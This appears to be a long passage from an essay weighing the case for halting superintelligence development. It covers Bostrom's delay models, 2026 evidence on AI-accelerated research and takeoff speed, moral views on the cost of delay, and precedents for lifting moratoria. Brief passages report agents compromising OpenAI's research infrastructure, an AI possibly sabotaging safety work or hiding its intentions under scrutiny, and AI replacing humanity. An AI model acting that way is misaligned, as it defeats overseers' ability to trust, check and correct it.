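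On these assumptions, a system that starts at 20% is about six times as likely to pass its first three tests as one that starts at 80%. But a system that starts at 5% is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass them as one that starts at 20%. The tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system but poor at telling a fairly safe one from a moderately dangerous one. Even so, they usually shorten the wait or reduce the risk at launch, because the decision-maker can launch sooner after good results and hold back after bad ones. In most cases the best policy includes a short delay. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

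The worked example assumes that a timely halt on a warning in a fast takeoff would avert half the risk. On that assumption, waiting is justified only if such a halt is at least 88% likely. If the halt averted three quarters of the risk instead, the threshold would fall to about 57%.

The main weakness is that Bostrom treats AGI as something people can build, control and study before deciding whether to launch it. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure without any launch. If AGI were dangerous during training, the most productive period for safety research would also be one of the most dangerous. A fast takeoff makes this worse, because a self-improving system would keep changing during the weeks or months of phase 2a unless somebody stopped it from improving. Researchers who relied on the system's help would also need to know that it wasn't sabotaging their work.

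Bostrom acknowledges some practical difficulties. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead to take precautions, since that requires no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months. He also says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. A late pause might be the best one available and still be the hardest to carry out, which is Grace's point.

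### Evidence on the speed of AI progress

Evidence about takeoff speed improved a great deal in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

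This trend has been hard to predict. *METR Time Horizons* contains a forecast from early 2026 that growth, already about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted a best time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with 5 for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

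The original guess now looks fairly good, although the tasks have changed since then. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A government that relied on such measurements for its warning could easily mistake noise for a sudden acceleration, or miss a real one.

Time horizons are also a better guide to tasks with checkable answers than to tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff thought none of the results were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that it may not have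 accelerated as much on tasks with less checkable answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. If AI research depends mainly on choosing good questions, these weaknesses could slow a takeoff considerably.

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that AI agents had completed without human help 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In its September report, OpenAI noted that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour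 tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it isn't obvious what counts as leading a piece of research, so the rise is probably more informative than the 26% figure.

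Speeding up individual workers doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company, so the most relevant evidence is about the overall rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, reports that METR's staff spent months investigating that rate at Anthropic with unusual access. They concluded that AI capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

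Other people can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding still matters because METR is independent and disclosed how much it had to leave out, but it is weaker evidence than a published measurement would be.

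### Models of a software-driven takeoff

Until a few years ago, people argued about takeoff mostly by analogy. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself to become superintelligent suddenly, perhaps before the economy had changed much. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2018 for a slower takeoff, in which world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. In 2021 and 2022 they compared forecasts about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano thought it about 8% likely and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which slightly favors Yudkowsky, but only after years of visible improvement, as Christiano's view would suggest. Neither view now helps much in estimating how many months of warning governments would get.

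More recent models focus on software, because AI could improve its own algorithms without any new chips. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought described this process using *r*, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

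If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long and progress is steady. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows. If *r* is 2, each takes 71% as long as the last. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better. If the first took six months, all ten would take just under 20 months with an *r* of 2, compared with five years with an *r* of 1.

Critics point out that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose computing power is fixed and matters as much as research labor, so that doubling the labor raises total research effort by a factor of only √2, or 1.41. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. If *r* is 2, every doubling takes the same time, and progress is steady instead of explosive. A fast takeoff could therefore depend on how well labor can replace experiments, which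 is hard to measure. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analyzed data on leading AI companies and found that labor and computing power could readily replace each other under one reasonable method but not under another.

The METR investigation has made the strongest bottleneck view, that extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, less plausible. Anthropic's progress had sped up even though its computing power hadn't started growing faster, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this to rule out that view. He still thinks a bottleneck could plausibly appear somewhat later. Some algorithms may also become useful only at larger scales, so developers who couldn't increase their computing power might never discover them. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable". Even without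 one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that people could handle that.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same investigation. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor would have to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelvefold. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which assumes such gains continue to compound, leads to superintelligence within a year.

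Each step in that calculation adds uncertainty, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Controlled experiments would be more reliable, but so far they are small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, matching in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. The study compared only two models on one task, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a tenfold gain over working without AI.

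Forecasts of takeoff speed still vary widely. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, superintelligence arrives about nine months after AI becomes better than any human programmer. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. If the 20% figure is a fair estimate of the chance of fast takeoff, waiting is justified in the worked example only if a timely warning and halt are at least about 79% likely.

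### How much warning governments would get

The evidence counts against the idea that a fast takeoff would give no warning, with superintelligence appearing overnight from systems that seemed harmless. AI's growing role in AI research has been visible for months, and people inside the companies have drawn attention to the danger. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

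But the public learned late about the acceleration at Anthropic. By the time METR published its assessment, progress had been running at about twice its earlier pace for a year, and most of the best evidence was still secret. A year's lag would matter little if takeoff lasted fifteen years, but if Cotra's extrapolation is right, only a year remains.

The time needed to act is probably a bigger problem than the time needed to notice. If superintelligence is a year away and, as MIRI thinks possible, monitoring infrastructure takes several years to build, even a perfect warning today would come too late for a well-enforced worldwide halt. Governments could order companies to stop much sooner and work out the details afterwards, but they would have to trust rivals whose compliance they couldn't yet check. People who prefer to wait for a warning before halting therefore have at least as much reason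 as anyone to want the infrastructure for a halt built in advance.

They also need to decide beforehand what would count as a warning. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses it when capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment that same week, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

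## What delay costs people alive now and later generations

If governments halt AI and later learn that it would have been safe, they can lift the halt and build superintelligence then, and humanity as a whole will have lost some time. But lifting the halt does nothing for a patient who died of cancer in its fourth year and whom a superintelligence would have cured in the second year. A mistaken halt is therefore recoverable for some people and not for others, so the precautionary argument depends on whose losses count.

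On the person-affecting view, only a choice's effects on people who would exist anyway matter. On the impersonal view, future people count fully, whoever they turn out to be. Extinction is terrible on both views because it kills everyone alive, but on the impersonal view the loss of all later generations is usually far worse. Deaths during a halt weigh much more in the comparison on the person-affecting view, because those generations don't count.

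### The surgery analogy and the 97% threshold

In the 2026 paper where he recommends a late pause, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people currently die each day.

He therefore rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, which suggests that people who don't play are safe. He instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but the risk accumulates. The operation might kill the patient at once, or it might bring many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skillful surgeon and risk dying first.

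Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

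(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This result is less relevant to a halt than it looks, because the model compares building superintelligence with never building it, and most advocates of a halt want to build it eventually. The threshold also depends on the size of the benefit, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing a random 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that the lottery's results would be very unequal. Those are good reasons to reject the lottery, but neither comes from the model, so average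 life expectancy can't be all that matters.

### How long to wait

A more useful model lets people choose when to launch. Research lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same fraction every year, while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that gives people alive today the longest average life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where

- *t*\* is the best delay in years,
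- *p*₀ is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if people launched it today,
- *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces that chance (if it falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a yearly fall of 10% gives an *r* of about 0.105),
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%,
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, and
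- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The quantity in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of about 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the quantity in brackets is only 1.07, and the best delay is about eight months.

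The answers differ so much because the formula sets one level of risk at which to launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the starting risk. With these numbers, that level is about 19%. A starting risk of 20% is already close to it, but a starting risk of 50% would take more than nine years to fall that far. Below 19%, another year of research would save fewer people from AI than would die of other causes during that year.

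In the model, the best time to launch superintelligence is therefore when it still has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. Readers who find that monstrous may be counting something the model leaves out, such as future generations. They may also doubt its inputs, one of which is questionable even on the person-affecting view.

### Which death rate to use

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is too high by enough to matter, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why their estimates differ. He uses 0.75%, the figure from his own test for a slowdown. If Bostrom's formula uses that rate and the risk still falls by 10% a year, the best delay lengthens to about 20 years for a starting risk of 50% and about 11 years for a starting risk of 20%.

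Carlsmith's rate is the share of living people who currently die each year, while Bostrom's is the constant death rate, the same at every age, that would leave people with 40 more years on average. The two differ because the risk of death rises steeply with age. Most people alive today are fairly young and unlikely to die soon, though nearly all of them will die within several decades.

Neither 2.5% nor 0.75% is realistic as a constant annual death rate. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths this year, more than three times as many as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day implies. At 0.75%, the average person would live for another 133 years.

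The relevant death rate for deciding whether to wait one more year is the share of people now alive who would die in that year. Carlsmith's rate is therefore the better choice for the next few years, but it becomes too low later in a long delay because those people would be older. A rate of 1%, chosen here only to allow for some aging, gives delays a little shorter than Carlsmith's but still far longer than Bostrom's.

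| Yearly death rate | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 1% | 9 years | 17 years | 8% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith) | 11 years | 20 years | 6% |

The case against a halt depends heavily on the assumed death rate. With a more realistic rate, the best delay in a model that counts only people alive today is about a decade or longer at either level of risk. But the model would not support a halt over a small risk. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is zero at all three death rates.

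The results also depend on how fast research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. In Bostrom's table, if the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little. Some of his refinements change the delay less. For people who discount future years by 3% annually, the 9.4-year delay lengthens to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years.

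Individuals also differ widely from the average. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying within the year would do best with an immediate launch if the launch risk is 20%, and with a delay of about three years if it is 50%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so he loses almost nothing by waiting another year.

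Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. One objection is that people have had a full life by 70, which would shift priority to the young and favor waiting. Bostrom doubts that people stop valuing life at that age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

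### Doubts about the promised life extension

Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked 1,400 years as the life expectancy after launch "somewhat arbitrarily". A higher figure would do little to weaken his argument. With a life expectancy of a million years, his formula gives delays of about 9 years and 5 months, hardly different from the results for 1,400 years, because when the gain is that large, the chance of living to receive it matters most.

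A much smaller gain in lifespan would justify a longer delay. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be about 19 years for a risk that starts at 50% and 11 years for one that starts at 20%, even with Bostrom's high death rate. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence stopping aging, or coming close to it, rather than only improving treatments for particular diseases.

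Another commenter asked why everyone should expect to benefit. If only 3,000 billionaires got the extra centuries, the average life worldwide would lengthen by a few hours. That case is extreme, since effective medicines tend to spread, but unequal access would reduce the number of people who lose out from a halt. Slow delivery is a weaker objection, because even if a cure takes ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrives, a one-year halt makes all patients wait a year longer.

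People might also find ways to slow aging without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would make a long delay much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years anyway, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Critics object that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a fair criticism because his paper models so much else in detail. Bostrom replies that progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

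Some people propose cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later, for those who would die during a delay. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the loss from those deaths, and he thinks the real chance is well below that.

### What people want besides a long life

In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out some of people's preferences. They may want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. This objection doesn't depend on the impersonal view, because if people alive today care what happens after they die, extinction frustrates their wishes as well as shortening their lives.

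Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for children and grandchildren favors a later launch, while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, so the effects may roughly cancel. This argument covers only concern for people who already exist. Bostrom says the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he left for future work.

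Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to the length of the delay. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%, an exchange most parents would probably accept.

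Commenters disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. One doubted that they care much, citing falling birth rates, the way people save and spend, and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive stayed happy. The evidence suggests that most people care about humanity's survival but give future generations far less weight than the impersonal view does, although even a little weight is enough to favor a longer delay.

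Habryka also argued that a purely person-affecting rule would have been disastrous in the past, because earlier generations would have had to stake humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality, and people today might well not exist. Under the go/no-go model, a medieval king should have used a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone. Few people can accept that, which is a strong argument against treating the person-affecting view as the whole of morality, but it doesn't show that deaths during a halt are unimportant.

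The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar objections and adds one about consent. He guesses that ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Unlike the patient in the surgery analogy, who decides only about her own life, an AI company would be deciding for billions of people who never agreed to the risk.

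Opponents of a halt can answer that dying patients never agreed to the halt either. The strength of that comparison depends on whether delaying a cure harms people or only withholds a benefit from them. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure harms nobody, but someone who forcibly stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. A halt is more like stopping the surgeon, because governments would enforce it. Still, most people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than stopping a rescue that would itself endanger bystanders.

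Häggström suspects Bostrom of making it easy to retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. Readers may conclude that companies should race ahead, and when someone objects, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. The suspicion has some basis, since Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view. But he says at the start of the paper that other important factors would affect the best timing, and he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. He also told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision.

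### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom is better known for defending almost the opposite conclusion. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" takes the impersonal view and begins with an apparent case for haste. The stars are burning fuel that a technologically advanced civilization could use to support enormous numbers of happy lives, so every year of delay loses more potential lives than have ever existed.

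But a delay loses only a small part of that future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion equally valuable years. A 50-year delay loses one part in 20 million of the total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains one part in 100, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Bostrom reaches a figure of that size and concludes that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity reaches such a future than about when.

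People who die during the delay still count on this view, but future people vastly outnumber them. Häggström cites Bostrom's claim in a 2013 paper that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. That implies a future of at least 10 quadrillion people. If so, a halt that caused a billion deaths by delaying medicine would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by just a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

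Critics can call the argument fanatical when it relies on such tiny reductions in risk, but an advocate of a halt doesn't need to rely on them. If a halt would lower the risk by five percentage points, the advocate could assume a future population 100,000 times smaller and still reach the same conclusion. With only 100 billion future people, that reduction would save an expected 5 billion of them and 400 million of the people alive now.

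"Astronomical Waste" doesn't justify waiting forever. Its case for delay assumes that a later start leads to a future about as good, so it fails if the halt becomes permanent or if some other disaster destroys civilization first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of such a disaster against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". Selfish people who valued their own survival would take even greater risks.

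Carlsmith considers it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at risk, and he thinks concern for them strengthens the case for some years of delay.

### If AI carried civilization on

The argument in "Astronomical Waste" applies most simply to a catastrophe like a giant asteroid impact, which would leave nobody to build a future. Matthew Barnett argues that AI is different because an AI that killed or replaced humanity might go on to settle other planets and create vast numbers of conscious minds. A utilitarian who thinks species is morally irrelevant should count those minds too, and might find that little of the future's value had been lost.

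Barnett compares this to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. He agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed. But if that is the main reason to prevent it, he thinks advocates must weigh those deaths against other deaths of people now alive, including those that a delay would cause. In his example, a ten-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. The pause would save about 80 million people in expectation, but about 680 million would die during it, and he supposes that AI-enabled medicine could have saved them.

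One answer is that AI systems might not be conscious, in which case their civilization could be rich and busy but contain no happiness. Barnett replies that advocates of delay rarely defend this claim, and that many of them hold theories of consciousness on which a machine could be conscious. Neither side can simply assume it is right, and it would be reckless to replace the only beings known to have valuable lives with ones whose inner lives we can only guess at.

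Other critics think that AI systems would value the wrong things. Human children usually share much of their parents' outlook because they have similar brains and grow up in a related culture. A misaligned AI's goals could be almost anything, and most possible goals don't involve making anyone happy. Barnett answers that AI won't have random goals because developers train it on human writing, and that nobody has shown its goals would produce less well-being than human ones. This answer is more plausible for today's chatbots than for a system that has killed eight billion people.

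To succeed on the impersonal view, Barnett's objection also requires the expected value of an AI future to be practically equal to that of a human one, or greater. If an AI civilization would be half as valuable as a human one, extinction would lose half the future's value instead of all of it, and lowering its probability by one percentage point would still be worth five million years of delay. Even if the AI civilization were 99% as valuable, the same reduction would be worth 100,000 years of delay.

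He suggests that it might be greater, and that people who know so little should suspend judgment. But people who suspend judgment also have a reason to avoid doing anything permanent. If humans survive a delay, they can study machine consciousness and still decide to create AI successors. If AI replaces them first, nobody can reverse that decision for them. A utilitarian could reject this argument for delay only by expecting humans to choose badly.

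People who aren't utilitarians may answer that humanity's survival matters in itself, or that the living have obligations to past and future generations that they can't meet by handing the world to machines. Barnett would call the first view a preference for one's own species. That may be accurate, but such a preference isn't obviously a mistake, and many people would keep it after hearing his argument.

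### Which moral views support the asymmetry

The premise that an unneeded halt loses only time that can be recovered is strongest on the impersonal view, provided that governments eventually lift the halt and that an AI civilization would be a poor substitute for a human one. The deaths during the halt are permanent, but that loss is a tiny fraction of what extinction would destroy. The premise also has support, for much the same reason, on views that give humanity's survival great value of its own.

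On a strict person-affecting view, the premise is false if superintelligence would end aging. At the present death rate, about 14% of the people now alive, or 1.1 billion, would die during a 20-year halt, and the share would be higher once their aging is taken into account. Extinction would still be about seven times as bad, but the worked example treats it as a hundred times as bad. Delay would cause the example's loss of 0.01 in only about 16 months. With the example's other numbers unchanged, a halt would stop being worthwhile after eight or nine years.

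If superintelligence would improve medicine without making lives much longer, the person-affecting view again favors caution, because the people who die waiting would lose less. Including what living people want for their descendants also strengthens the case for caution under this view.

These views often agree about a delay of a few years. If the risk is 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, then at a realistic death rate even someone who counts only present lives should want to wait about a decade. The views disagree about small risks and long halts. A 5% risk, falling at the same rate, justifies no delay for the sake of people now alive, but could justify a long one for the sake of later generations. A halt lasting decades, which MIRI's treaty proposal anticipates, would require many people now alive to give up their own chance of a longer life for people not yet born.

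## Whether a halt could be lifted again

Humanity can recover from a mistaken halt only if governments eventually lift it. If they never did, humanity would permanently lose the benefits of a safe superintelligence.

In the worked example, halting has an expected loss of 0.0735 (0.0635 from the remaining risk of catastrophe and 0.01 from delay), compared with 0.127 for continuing. If never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, continuing would be better if the chance that a halt would be permanent were above about 6%. If it were half as bad, the threshold would be about 12.5%. If it were a tenth as bad, even a halt that was certain to be permanent would be better than continuing, since its loss of 0.1 is less than 0.127.

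### Barnett's estimate

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a halt might last far longer than its supporters intended. He put the chance of an indefinite halt at 10% to 50%. He defined an indefinite halt as legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation.

The 10–50% range is Barnett's 2023 guess at the chance that society would impose such restrictions at all, not the chance that they would never end once imposed. If MIRI's draft treaty worked as intended, it would count as an indefinite halt even if governments lifted it at exactly the right time. The range therefore can't be compared with the 6% limit above.

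Barnett sees three ways a halt could last indefinitely. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, they could keep extending a temporary one, or they could set safety rules so strict that no developer could meet them. He compares the last case to nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

He expects a halt to be extended by default, for two reasons. First, an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers may never be able to prove that it is safe. Second, unused chips and algorithms would pile up during a halt, creating an overhang. The larger the overhang, the more abrupt progress could be afterwards, so lifting the halt would look more dangerous every year. This second reason is weaker if the halt also restricts research and chip production, because less would pile up.

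### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Past moratoria on other technologies suggest what decides whether a ban ends. In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They also called for an international meeting, held at Asilomar, California, the following February. The scientists there agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Nobody had to prove that the experiments were harmless, and the people who had called for the moratorium wanted to do the research.

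In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, so that it could assess the risks and adopt a policy. The National Institutes of Health resumed funding in December 2017, once officials had a framework for reviewing proposals. Lifting the pause therefore depended on having a review process rather than on showing that the research was safe. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 the White House ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

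In California, by contrast, a temporary ban on human reproductive cloning became permanent. The state adopted the ban for five years in 1997, soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and made it permanent in 2002, before it expired. Many countries adopted bans with no end date. Cloned animals often died young or had serious defects, few people wanted to clone themselves, and many found the idea repugnant. The end date in California's law guaranteed that the state would reconsider the ban, but there was hardly anyone to argue for lifting it.

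Germany's experience with nuclear power is more worrying for anyone who expects a safety review to lift a halt. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the country's oldest reactors for three months. Its reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. Parliament still voted that summer to close every plant by 2022. Decades-old public hostility to nuclear power apparently influenced the decision more than the review did.

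Barnett also lists the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 as one that became a ban, but it broke down before the ban was agreed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. A 1963 treaty then imposed a lasting ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, so governments could go on developing weapons.

In these cases, an end date mattered less than whether powerful people wanted the technology back and whether anyone could meet the condition for resuming. Demand for advanced AI is enormous, which makes it more like recombinant DNA than cloning. Stigma could still outweigh demand, as it did in Germany. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if it comes from practical decisions by officials than if it comes from a mass movement against the very idea of superintelligence. But advocates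 may need such a movement to get a halt at all.

### Two ways to postpone forever

Even governments that intended to lift a halt might keep putting it off. One mechanism Bostrom describes is hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate consequences much more weight than later ones. He compares the delay to that of someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water.

Suppose a minister gives full weight to what happens this year and half weight to anything later. Lifting the halt would cause a fright with a harm of 10 that year and bring a benefit of 15 the year after. When the minister plans to lift it next year, both are halved, and the benefit of 7.5 outweighs the harm of 5. When next year arrives, the harm counts as 10 and the benefit still as 7.5, so the minister decides to wait another year, and the same thing happens every year.

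A halt could also be extended indefinitely without anyone being inconsistent, because the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry. Officials aged 45 might reasonably prefer to wait 20 years for a safer superintelligence. By then they would be 65 and keener to go ahead, but retired, and their 45-year-old successors would have the same reason to wait another 20 years. Older citizens would want the halt lifted each time but wouldn't have the power to lift it.

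Bostrom offers both mechanisms only as theoretical possibilities. The second assumes that officials think mainly of their own survival. A fixed rule for lifting the halt would help against either, if officials could tell when its conditions held.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires scientific consensus before a halt is lifted, so governments wouldn't have to write a technical standard years in advance. But scientists may find it hard to agree about systems that nobody is allowed to build, and the statement doesn't specify whose agreement is needed. A few pessimists could prolong the halt for decades if nearly every expert had to agree, but if a bare majority were enough, governments might lift it while a large minority still expected a catastrophe.

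Proof of safety is a much higher standard. Barnett doubts that developers could meet it within decades and suggests it might take centuries. This is a good objection to any law that requires strict proof, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask for such a law.

Carlsmith prefers approval one step at a time. Before training each more capable model, a developer would submit a new safety case, an argument backed by evidence that this step is safe enough. The standard could change with circumstances. If secret projects were catching up, for example, further delay would achieve less, and regulators might reasonably accept more risk.

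Regulators have reopened a market in stages before. In November 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration told the company 23andMe to stop selling genetic health reports. The agency authorized a single test in 2015 and tests for ten conditions in 2017.

Step-by-step approval seems the least likely of these conditions to make a halt endless, because each decision is smaller and regulators can learn from the previous one. It is also the most vulnerable to a fast takeoff, in which a single approved step might lead from a controllable model to an uncontrollable one. Bostrom adds that sensible criteria could be difficult to specify precisely enough.

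How soon people could meet a condition for lifting a halt depends on what they do during it. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem of controlling AI to the smarter people who result. He expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. He would rather have AI systems do much of the safety research, which could be far quicker but requires a halt that lets researchers run fairly capable models.

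### Approval between rival states

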